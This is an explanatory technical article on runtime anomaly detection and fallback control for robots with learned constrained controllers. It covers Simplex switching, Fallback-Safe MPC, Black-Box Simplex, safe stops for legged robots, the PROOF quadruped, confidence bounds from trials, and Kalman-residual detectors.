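# Runtime anomaly detection and fallback control for constrained robots

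## What a runtime monitor and a fallback controller do

Runtime anomaly detection and fallback control together form a safety system for robots whose main controller cannot be fully verified. A monitor checks the robot's sensor readings while it works. When the readings can no longer be trusted, a simpler, more cautious fallback controller takes over and typically slows or stops the robot.

A runtime monitor and fallback controller are especially important for constrained agents, which are controllers, usually learned, that pursue a task while keeping a separately measured safety cost within a limit. Even after long training, a constrained agent can exceed that limit because it acts on its observations (its sensor readings) rather than on the true state of the robot and its surroundings.

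As an example, a warehouse robot carries bins along aisles where people also walk. Its main controller, the capable but unverified program that normally runs it, is a neural network that steers using 10 camera images a second. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s², and in normal operation always has at least 1.5 m of clear floor ahead. Stopping from full speed takes one second and 0.75 m (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), which leaves 0.75 m for everything that must happen before the brakes act. Over an 8-hour shift, the controller receives 288,000 images.

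### The safety limit and what it covers

Researchers usually specify a constrained agent as a constrained Markov decision process. At every step the robot is in some state and takes some action, and the designer attaches two numbers to the result: a reward r for progress on the task and a cost c for breaking a safety limit. For the warehouse robot, r might count metres travelled towards the delivery point, and c might be 1 for every step in contact with a person or a rack and 0 otherwise. A policy π is the rule that picks actions. Its expected total reward is R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] and its expected total cost is C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ], where γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Training then looks for the policy that

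maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. This is the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same problem for episodes of fixed length, under dynamics that the learner does not know in advance.

The budget d limits average cost, so single runs may exceed it. Liu and colleagues call a problem "tempting" if some policy would earn more reward by breaking the limit, which is usually the case. They prove that the best permitted policy in such a problem has an expected cost of exactly d, leaving no margin, because an agent with a lower expected cost could earn more reward by occasionally following the riskier policy.

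*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies which pass normal safety tests can still break their limits when someone alters their observations. The paper writes the observation as o = h(s), a function of the true state s. The policy picks its action from o, but the cost depends on s. Training establishes C(π) ≤ d for the h that held during training. If h changes, the same policy takes different actions in the same states, and that bound no longer covers its cost.

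Small errors in a constrained robot's observations can greatly raise its cost. Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots with a standard constrained method. In one task, a car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred cost for crossing them or speeding. On clean observations, its average cost was 0.16 per episode. The experimenters then shifted each number in the observation by at most 0.05, in the direction that raised the cost most, and the average cost rose to 184. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so a supervisor who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement. These were worst-case shifts, computed using the agent's own learned value estimates, and random noise of the same size should do less harm. A cruder attack, which disturbed the car's actions in risky states, raised the cost only to 3.7. Still, these agents had been trained to limit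 cost, and that training gave them almost no protection against the worst-case shifts.

A policy can stay within a cost limit despite imperfect sensing. In a small grid world with noisy observations, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a planned policy with a cost of 0.684 against a limit of about 0.692. The policy kept to the edge of the grid and earned a reward of 3.426, about 18 per cent less than the 4.162 earned by a fully informed policy, which used the central corridor. However, the planner had an exact model of the noise. Liu and colleagues also reduced the car's cost under attack to about zero by training it on attacked observations, but it lost a tenth of its normal reward, and they tested it on shifts of the size they had trained for. *TCRL* (2026), which proposes another robust training method for constrained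 agents, still describes observation noise and manipulation as a significant challenge to safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), on drones with degraded satellite navigation, presents runtime mechanisms as a complement to such training or a substitute for it. "Complement" seems the better word, because robust training deals with the errors its designers modelled and a monitor is meant to deal with the others.

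### Why observations go wrong

The simplest cause is sensor failure, where the data changes even though the environment has not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a camera that produces blurred images, a mounting that degrades until the sensor vibrates, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. In the warehouse, it might be grease on the lens or a frozen video stream.

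In unfamiliar conditions, a working sensor can produce an accurate image that resembles nothing in the training data, which engineers call an out-of-distribution input. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. They relate such cases to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers claim safety. Staying within that domain is not enough to prevent errors. A car built for Europe may misread a rare European traffic sign because the training set held too few examples, even though the sign, unlike a Chinese one, lies inside the car's domain.

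Deliberate manipulation differs from both because somebody chooses the error. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, argues that engineers of mobile phone networks can calculate a risk from the rate of random errors, but that chosen errors have no such rate. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, either. If a handset's owner deliberately causes a poor signal, the handset will report it truthfully and pass every cryptographic check. Similarly, an attacker could hang a large photograph of empty floor across a robot's aisle, and the camera would record it accurately. An attacker who knows how the monitor works may also choose errors too small to trigger it.

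The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. A fogged lens and foggy air produce similar images, and Hodge and colleagues group hardware faults and bad weather under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The safety concern is a perception fault, which is an error in the estimated state larger than the controller's designers allowed for. Perception faults do not always coincide with strange inputs. The robot may correctly estimate its distance from a stack of pallets in unfamiliar wrapping, and it may get that distance wrong when the image is ordinary.

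### The Simplex architecture

The idea of pairing a capable controller with a trusted one is older than learned robots. It began as a response to factory managers who refused to change working software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never installed a proven process improvement because the last code change had shut down the line. They proposed the Simplex architecture, which runs new software while a trusted safety controller stands by. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, set out the control questions and applied the design to a vapour-deposition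 system of the kind semiconductor makers use.

Lui Sha generalized this idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system runs the fast program, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails or time runs out, so the result is always correct and usually quick.

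Control is harder, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command that would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could still stabilise it, and to reject all others. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

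Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, break the architecture into functional parts:

- the plant, which is the physical machine;
- the main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot;
- the fallback, which continuously computes a safe response;
- the boundary monitor, which watches for an approaching violation;
- the decision logic, which selects the command that reaches the plant.

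In each control cycle, the main controller computes a command, and the monitor uses a model of the robot to predict the state that command would lead to. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe starting from that state, the robot executes the main controller's command. Otherwise, it executes the fallback controller's command instead.

The test must check that the robot can still avoid breaking a limit, not just that it hasn't broken one yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has broken no limit yet, but it is going too fast to stop in time. For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle, the condition is v² ≤ 2ab, where v is the speed, a the distance and b the braking rate. At full speed, the warehouse robot satisfies this condition only if the obstacle is at least 0.75 m away. The fallback must also bring the robot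 into a recovery set, which is a set of states where it can remain indefinitely using trustworthy measurements. Standing still is the obvious candidate.

This architecture suits learned controllers because engineers have to verify only the fallback, the monitor and the switch, and can retrain the main controller without repeating that work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not match the main controller's abilities, so it can be simple enough to verify. Engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues applied the architecture to mobile robots with a main controller that had learned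 by imitation. They report that the architecture preserved safety when they injected faults.

An active set invariance filter is closely related to Simplex, but it adjusts commands instead of replacing the controller. It takes the proposed command u* and finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u*‖², the squared distance between them, among those that keep the machine inside a region where it can remain safe. Near a rack, such a filter would slow the warehouse robot gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would let it run on and then brake hard. Papers disagree about which approach is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, the rapid flipping between commands, with switching designs, while Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of filters. When observations are faulty, it matters more that a filter has to calculate its correction from an estimated state, so a wrong estimate gives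 a wrong correction. A switch can hand over to a fallback that doesn't use the suspect sensor.

### A second trigger for the switch

The classic switch cannot make that handover at the right moment because its trigger depends on the state. Sha and colleagues wrote in 1995, "We assume that the plant states are observable and controllable." Three decades later, Al-Eryani finds that in every statement of the guarantee he knows of, the trigger uses either the true state or an estimate with bounded, random error.

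Suppose the warehouse camera freezes on a frame showing six metres of clear floor while the robot is heading for a parked pallet truck. The main controller keeps its speed. The switch compares the stopping distance of 0.75 m with the reported six metres and does not intervene, even as the true distance falls to 1.5 m, to 0.75 m and then to zero. Both programs have worked as designed. The same weakness affects most safeguards that act on the observed state. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that barrier filters, shields (which block forbidden actions) and learned recovery policies all lack the information they need when an obstacle is missing from the observation.

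So the switch needs a second trigger that checks the observations themselves. It might test whether a frame fits the previous frame, agrees with the wheel sensors or resembles the training images. Many detectors compute an anomaly score, a number that rises as the observations look less trustworthy, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. This trigger can fire even when the robot appears to be far from any boundary, as it must in the frozen-camera case. The state-based trigger is still needed to catch a bad command that follows from good observations.

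Aviation has long used similar monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that looks for failed or stale sensor signals and keeps the safety system from acting on them. In Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives towards the ground, a failure in a supporting subsystem blocks the automatic recovery, because a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the terrain. Blocking the recovery is sensible when a pilot is on board to take over. Nobody can take over from the warehouse robot, so the same alarm must start its fallback instead of blocking it.

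Perception Simplex, a design for cars, offers a closer model. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. Perception Simplex runs a conventional obstacle detector on laser-scanner (LiDAR) data alongside the learned perception system. The detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where the sensor and the algorithm determine k and b. If it finds a safety-critical obstacle that the learned system has missed, it forces a full stop. The detector checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that it can slow the car considerably even when the learned system has made no mistake.

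A second channel helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex layout does not establish this by itself, and that engineers must examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing. The fallback may also share a fault with the main controller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, observe that Simplex copes with software failures but may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged machine no longer behaves like the one the fallback was designed for. With its brakes at half strength, the warehouse robot would need 1.5 m to stop from full speed, which is all the clear floor it can count on. That leaves no room for the distance it travels before the alarm is raised.

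## Choosing a fallback and proving it safe

A fallback can use only the measurements still available after a fault, so its design starts with the sensors that will keep working. When the warehouse robot's camera freezes, the robot can no longer measure its distance to whatever is ahead, but its wheel sensors still measure its speed. Knowing its speed is enough for the robot to brake to a standstill and stay there, but not to steer around a pallet truck.

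In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) build a control method on this distinction. They assume the robot always has an accurate fallback measurement y = g(x), where x is the true state and g is a known function. They consider only robots whose full state cannot be reconstructed from y, since otherwise the robot would not need learned perception. They also point out that earlier designs often relied on fallbacks, such as handing over to a human, that were simply assumed to be safe.

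Designers of real systems should check how accurate y is. If the warehouse robot brakes on a greasy floor and its wheels lock, the wheel sensors read zero speed while the robot is still sliding.

### Recovery sets and recoverable sets

Write the robot's motion as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where u is the command and w is a disturbance, such as a push or a gust of wind, from a known bounded set W. Let X be the safe set, the states in which the robot breaks no safety limit. A subset X_R of X is a recovery set if some recovery policy π_R, which takes only y as input, keeps the robot inside it indefinitely:

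f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W.

The recoverable set contains the recovery set and is usually much larger. A state belongs to it if some fallback plan, also using only y, brings the robot into X_R within a fixed number of steps and keeps it in X on the way, whatever disturbances from W occur.

For the warehouse robot, we assume the obstacles are stationary and describe the state by the speed v and the clear distance a. The recovery set is every state with v = 0 and no contact, and the recovery policy is to hold the brake. The recoverable set is every state that meets the earlier braking condition, v² ≤ 2ab, which at full speed requires 0.75 m of clear floor.

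The robot can't measure the distance a exactly, so a single plan has to work for every true distance that the estimate allows. If the camera's reading can be off by 0.2 m in normal operation, it must be at least 0.95 m to guarantee that the robot can stop.

### How Fallback-Safe MPC keeps a plan ready

In model predictive control (MPC), a robot uses a model of its own motion to plan a short sequence of commands, executes the first, and then plans again from its new position. Sinha and colleagues add a second plan to each cycle.

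The designers first choose a tolerated error set E, which contains the errors they accept in the state estimate x̂. An error outside E counts as a perception fault. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The perception system produces x̂, and the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm.
2. If there is no alarm, the planner looks for two plans together: a task plan, which may use the estimates, and a fallback plan, which may use only y.
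3. For the fallback plan, the planner computes every state that the robot could reach under any error in E and any disturbance in W. All of these states must lie in X, and those at the end of the plan must lie in X_R.
4. Both plans must start with the same command, which the robot executes.
5. If there is an alarm, the robot stops planning. It follows the rest of the fallback plan from the previous cycle and then switches to the recovery policy.

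The old fallback plan is usable because it and the task plan share their first command. If an alarm is raised at step t + 1, the newest estimate is unreliable, so the robot cannot plan from it. But the robot has just executed the first command of both plans made at step t, so it is already one step into a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set.

In the warehouse, the shared command might be to continue at full speed for another tenth of a second, which covers 0.15 m. Braking takes another 0.75 m and the tolerated error E is 0.2 m, so the planner can allow that command only if the camera reports at least 1.10 m of clear floor. If the designers raised E to 0.6 m, the requirement would rise to 1.5 m, which is all the clear floor the robot can count on, and any larger E would force it to slow down. With a very small E, ordinary estimates would count as faults and the robot would keep stopping.

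Sinha and colleagues prove by induction that this procedure keeps the robot within its limits both before and after the alarm. Suppose a valid fallback plan exists at step t. At step t + 1, the same plan without its first command still leads into the recovery set, and one extra step of the recovery policy keeps the robot there. So a valid plan exists at step t + 1 too, and the planner always has one before an alarm.

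The theorem assumes a valid plan and no alarm at the first step, a correct model f, disturbances that stay within W, and an accurate y. It also assumes that the estimation error stays inside E at every step before the alarm. The alarm may come in the same cycle as the fault, but if it comes even one cycle later, the theorem no longer applies. The control method therefore assumes timely detection, and Sinha and colleagues calibrate a monitor separately to make this likely.

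### Why a stop planned after the fault can fail

Sinha and colleagues use a simulated drone to show what goes wrong without a plan made in advance. The drone moves in a vertical plane, in wind that can push it sideways at about 0.33 m/s. Internal sensors measure its tilt and velocity, and a camera supplies its position. In normal operation, the position estimate lies within a 10 cm box around the true position. After the fault, the simulation replaces the estimate with random numbers. The controller has a perfect monitor, so these runs test the planning, not the detection.

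In one scenario, the drone tries to land using its camera. The fallback is to level out and climb, which needs no position measurement as long as the drone starts high enough and has open sky above it. With Fallback-Safe MPC, the drone abandoned the landing and flew away. The drone crashed into the ground under a comparison controller that assumed reliable perception, when the camera failed 1.5 seconds into the flight.

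In another scenario, the drone must cross a road and stay inside a bounded region of airspace. Climbing forever would take it out of that region, so the same drone with the same sensors needs a different fallback. It has to land, but not on the road, which splits the recovery set into two separate parts, the ground on the near side and the ground on the far side.

Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing on the near side of the road available as the drone approached. The drone slowed down and crossed only once the planner had found a fallback that would reach the far side. The comparison controller flew its normal route and planned a landing only after the camera had failed. It planned from a good estimate of the drone's position at the moment of failure, but by then no available plan could reach safe ground, and the drone came down on the road. A constrained agent that maximises reward up to its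 cost limit would tend towards the same mistake, because slowing down before the road lengthens every flight and helps only on the rare flight when the camera fails.

The road scenario also shows a gap in the theorem. The proof requires the recovery set to be stable for the estimates as well as for the true state. A drone parked near the edge of the road is safe, but an estimate a few centimetres off can place it on the road, and the planner then finds no valid plan. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and trigger the fallback whenever planning fails, though they saw no such failures in their runs. Designers who choose standing still as their recovery set should nevertheless expect to need the same trigger.

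### Proofs before deployment and checks at runtime

The warehouse robot's fallback is simple enough to verify with one line of algebra, but more complicated fallbacks need a computed proof. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, observe that many papers on Simplex designs assume the fallback has already been verified, although every guarantee depends on that verification.

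One method starts before deployment. Software computes every state the machine could reach from an initial region of states under the fallback controller. If none of these states is unsafe, the fallback is safe for the period the computation covers. To prove safety for all time, the software must also find a fixpoint, where further steps lead only to states it has already covered.

Fixpoints can be hard to find. The software cannot store the reachable states exactly, so it encloses them in shapes that are slightly too large, and the excess builds up with each step. If the shapes are simple, the region proven safe is smaller than the region that is actually safe, so the switch interrupts the main controller unnecessarily. Checking for a fixpoint with more complex shapes takes a lot of computation.

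Maderbacher and colleagues deal with this by continuing the proof while the machine runs. When the main controller proposes a command that would leave the proven region, the fallback takes over and the software analyses the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback is safe from that state, it adds the state to the region, and the switch will let the main controller enter it next time. If it cannot, it searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. As the region grows, the fallback should interrupt the main controller less often.

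*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the fallback planner safe in advance. The planner can be an unverified neural network because a trusted decision module checks each plan before the machine relies on it. In every cycle, the main controller proposes a command and the fallback planner extends it into a sequence. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning the machine would stay within its limits throughout the sequence and while repeating the last command forever. The module stores an accepted sequence in place of the old one, but keeps the old one if it rejects the new sequence or runs out of time. The machine then executes the next stored command.

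Safety follows because storage starts with a permanently safe sequence and the module only replaces it with another one, so every command that reaches the machine comes from a safe sequence. This holds even if both controllers are wrong. A poor fallback planner only reduces the machine's progress.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s guided through the same point by imperfect neural networks. When the networks alone flew three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart; the required separation was 1,500 feet. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin suggests the module intervened only when it had to, but it leaves very little room for error in the model.

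The method needs an accurate model and a good estimate of the current state. In a separate simulation of seven ground robots, Mehmood and colleagues added bounded sensor errors, and the decision module could still compute all possible outcomes in about 1.5 milliseconds. But the range of outcomes widened with every step, because a stored sequence of commands can't adjust to errors as it runs. Fallback-Safe MPC has an advantage here because its fallback can respond to the trusted measurement y.

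Like the classic switch, Black-Box Simplex fails if the camera freezes, because the module would test new sequences from the wrong starting position. An alarm on the observations could prevent this by making the module reject all new sequences. The robot would then carry out the last sequence accepted before the fault, which it can do without sensors.

If a robot can brake in a straight line, proving the fallback safe in advance is better, because the proof is easy to obtain and leaves nothing to compute in an emergency. Runtime checks are more useful when the safe manoeuvre depends on the situation, as it does in a group of 15 aircraft.

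### What stopping means for different machines

Engineers of industrial machinery distinguish three ways to stop:

- A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately.
- A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down and then removes it. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as a way to stop smoothly and safely.
- A Category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

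For the warehouse robot, a Category 1 stop means braking to a standstill and then switching off the motors. A Category 0 stop would also work if the robot had brakes that spring shut when they lose power, but without them it would keep rolling.

Other machines have to do more before they can switch off. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Both manoeuvres need measurements that may be unavailable after a perception fault, and pulling over can cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A drone cannot safely power off in the air because it would fall. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so for a group of them Mehmood and colleagues propose flying in circles that do not intersect until a human intervenes. This is not strictly a recovery set, because the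 aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

Legged robots have the same problem on the ground. A report on humanoid standards by IEEE (2025) notes that locking the joints and removing power is a conventional safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid in that state may topple, so the report advises engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop.

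According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added a safety controller outside its humanoid robot, Digit, and Digit then fell over whenever it had communication problems with that controller. Agility later put a safety computer on board and added a Category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to rest under control before losing power. The company still kept the robots behind physical barriers.

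Agility designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot stops or sits down when necessary to avoid hitting someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is a sensible way to approach a recovery set, because a low robot has less far to fall. But Digit 5 kneels when it detects a person, so these accounts do not show how it behaves when that detection fails.

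IEEE proposes a scale for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, fault or loss of power. At level 0 it loses power, and at level 1 it applies brakes. At level 2 it curls up to make itself smaller, regardless of what is around it. At level 3 it senses its surroundings and plans a way to a safe state. At level 4 it always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by keeping a posture from which it would fall away from people.

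This ranking can be wrong after a perception fault. A level 3 response depends on the sensors that may have failed, so the cruder level 2 response may be safer. Level 4 resembles Fallback-Safe MPC because the robot accepts some limits on its normal operation so that it always has a safe fallback.

### Safety standards for balancing robots

Manufacturers of balancing robots have had little official guidance on any of this. According to the proposal for a new international standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. IEEE found only one safety standard that does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1, which ANSI lists as reaffirmed in 2026. Its stability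 tests check only whether a heavy or badly placed load could tip the robot over.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes household and flying robots.

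China's plans are broader. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. These are plans to write standards, so a humanoid's maker is still largely responsible for showing that its stop is safe.

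### PROOF, a fallback that keeps walking

Some robots can keep working without a faulty sensor instead of stopping. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to climb and jump using a depth camera, and to walk using body sensing alone when the camera becomes unreliable. Body sensing means the joint angles and speeds, the robot's rotation, the direction of gravity and the robot's recent commands.

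Training took place in simulation, in two stages. First, a "teacher" controller learned to walk with an accurate map of the ground around it. On ordinary terrain such as slopes and stairs, the training program hid the map in 40 per cent of cases, so the teacher also learned to walk blind. Next, a "student" controller learned to imitate the teacher using depth images. The program sometimes corrupted these images for up to five seconds by blanking them, adding noise or covering parts with rectangles. During each corruption, the student had to copy the teacher's blind walking.

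The student also estimates its uncertainty about the terrain, and a learned gate uses that estimate to decide whether to let the camera's information through. When the gate closes, it sets all of that information to exactly zero, the same input the teacher received when it walked blind. The fallback therefore uses the same network rather than a separate program.

Wang and colleagues compared PROOF with two simpler versions. One used a teacher trained without blind walking, and the other kept the blind-walking training but had no uncertainty estimate or gate. The table gives the percentage of 100 simulated episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain despite strong camera corruption.

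| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blind practice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind practice, no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| PROOF | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a fallback to use. Blind practice alone raised success from zero to 73–96 per cent, and the gate added another 4–22 percentage points, with the largest gains on climbs. However, the corruptions were stronger forms of those used in training, so the table does not show how well PROOF handles unfamiliar faults.

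The tests also left out gaps and high platforms, because no robot can judge a jump without seeing where it will land. The teacher never practised blind walking on them either. If the camera failed just as the robot took off over a gap, PROOF would have no fallback. Nothing in its design keeps the robot out of such states, so it does not keep the robot inside the recoverable set described above. PROOF is also not strictly a constrained agent, because its training subtracted penalties for dangerous contact from the reward and set no separate cost limit.

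Wang and colleagues then tested the real robot with six kinds of camera trouble, using a covered lens, a bright torch, a waving mirror, motion blur, blank images and noise. They ran each on flat ground and on stairs with 15 cm steps, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, with five trials per combination. The robot succeeded in all 90 trials on flat ground and all 30 in which it stood still on the stairs, but failed in seven of the 60 in which it moved on the stairs. The torch and the mirror caused one failure each. Motion blur caused the other five, with two failures in five trials at 0.5 m/s and three in five at 1.0 m/s.

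The researchers produced the blur in software by mixing each depth image with earlier ones. A blurred staircase still looks like a staircase but appears slightly out of place, and the corruptions used in training did not include blur. A likely explanation for the failures is that the gate sometimes stayed open and the robot put its feet where the steps had been a moment earlier. Blank images caused no failures, even though they destroy far more information.

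### What a clean run of trials proves

PROOF's fallback has passed tests, but nobody has proved it safe. Most of the hardware results are a perfect five out of five, which is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the robot's true success rate in some condition is p and the trials are independent. The chance of five successes in a row is then p⁵. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

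p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

Five successes in five trials are therefore compatible with a fallback that fails almost half the time. In general, n successes without a failure give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the success rate. The 100 successes out of 100 in simulation support a success rate of at least 97 per cent. To support 99 per cent, a team would need 299 trials without a failure, and to support 99.9 per cent, 2,995.

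Pooling the 90 successes on flat ground gives a lower bound of about 97 per cent on the true success rate, but that is an average over this particular mix of faults and speeds, and one kind of fault could be much worse than the rest. By the same reasoning, two successes in five trials on fast, blurred stair climbs give an upper bound of about 81 per cent, so the robot probably fails on these climbs at least one time in five.

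A fallback with a mathematical proof still needs trials, because the proof depends on assumptions about the machine that may be false. For the warehouse robot, the main assumption is a braking rate of 1.5 m/s². Engineers can learn more from each trial by measuring the stopping distance than by recording success or failure. Five stops between 0.73 and 0.76 m would be good evidence that the brakes achieve the assumed rate, at least on that floor and with that load. If the distance instead rose from 0.75 to 0.95 m over the five stops, it would reveal a brake fault before the robot had hit anything.

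## Choosing what the detector measures

A fallback helps only if an alarm triggers it, and the alarm depends on an anomaly score. A detector cannot identify errors from an image alone, so it has to compare the image with something else, such as a physical model, a second sensor, the training data or the controller's own choices. The choice of comparison determines which faults the detector can find.

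Among the warehouse examples, a detector should raise an alarm for the frozen video, the greasy lens and the photograph of empty floor, but not for pallets in unfamiliar wrapping whose distance the robot estimates correctly.

### Residuals from a physical model

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value a model predicted for it. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement, compares it with the real one and moves its estimate part of the way towards it. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, write the residual as r = y − Cx̂, where y is the list of measurements, x̂ is the predicted state and the matrix C converts a state into measurements. Without a fault, r averages zero and has a known covariance Σ. The anomaly score is the normalised squared residual:

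z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

If the measurement errors are independent, z is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its normal variance. The division puts residuals in metres and metres per second on a common scale.

When the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements. Its mean is m and its variance is 2m. Designers can therefore choose a threshold for any false alarm rate, as *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) explains. For two measurements, Murguia and Ruths give thresholds of 4.60 for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and 9.21 for 1 per cent.

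Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a rack at 1.5 m/s and the camera has just put the rack 6.00 m away. The next image arrives 0.1 seconds later, so the model predicts 5.85 m. In normal operation the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05 m for distance and 0.03 m/s for speed. Now the video freezes. The camera reports 6.00 m again, while the wheel sensors report 1.53 m/s:

z = (0.15 / 0.05)² + (0.03 / 0.03)² = 9 + 1 = 10.

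This exceeds 9.21, so the first frozen image raises an alarm. A working camera that reported 5.90 m would have given z = 2, which is the average for two measurements.

The same test fails at low speed. At 0.3 m/s the model predicts 5.97 m and the frozen camera still reports 6.00 m, so z is only 1.36. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) makes the general point that even a statistically optimal test fails if the fault is small compared with the noise in the residual.

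Slow drift is more dangerous. If each distance reading is too long by 1 cm more than the last, and the filter moves its estimate halfway towards each reading, the residual settles at 2 cm and adds only 0.16 to z. After five seconds, the robot's estimate places the rack half a metre too far away, well beyond the 0.2 m error its fallback allows for. Adding up small residuals over time can reveal such a drift.

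A large residual also does not identify what is wrong. If the wheels lock on a greasy floor, the measured speed drops to zero while the camera correctly shows the rack approaching. The error may also lie in the model, which assumes that whatever lies ahead is stationary. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would therefore shift the distance reading by an extra 0.15 m and trigger the same alarm as the frozen video.

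### Disagreement between redundant sensors

A second sensor can remove the need to predict how things move. If a laser scanner measures the same distance as the camera, the detector can subtract one reading from the other. The true distance cancels, whether the obstacle is a rack or a walking person, leaving only the difference between the two sensors' errors. Engineers call this a parity check. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* derives a formal relationship between parity checks and Kalman filter residuals, so largely the same statistics apply to both. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) uses a residual test in a multi-sensor vehicle navigation system.

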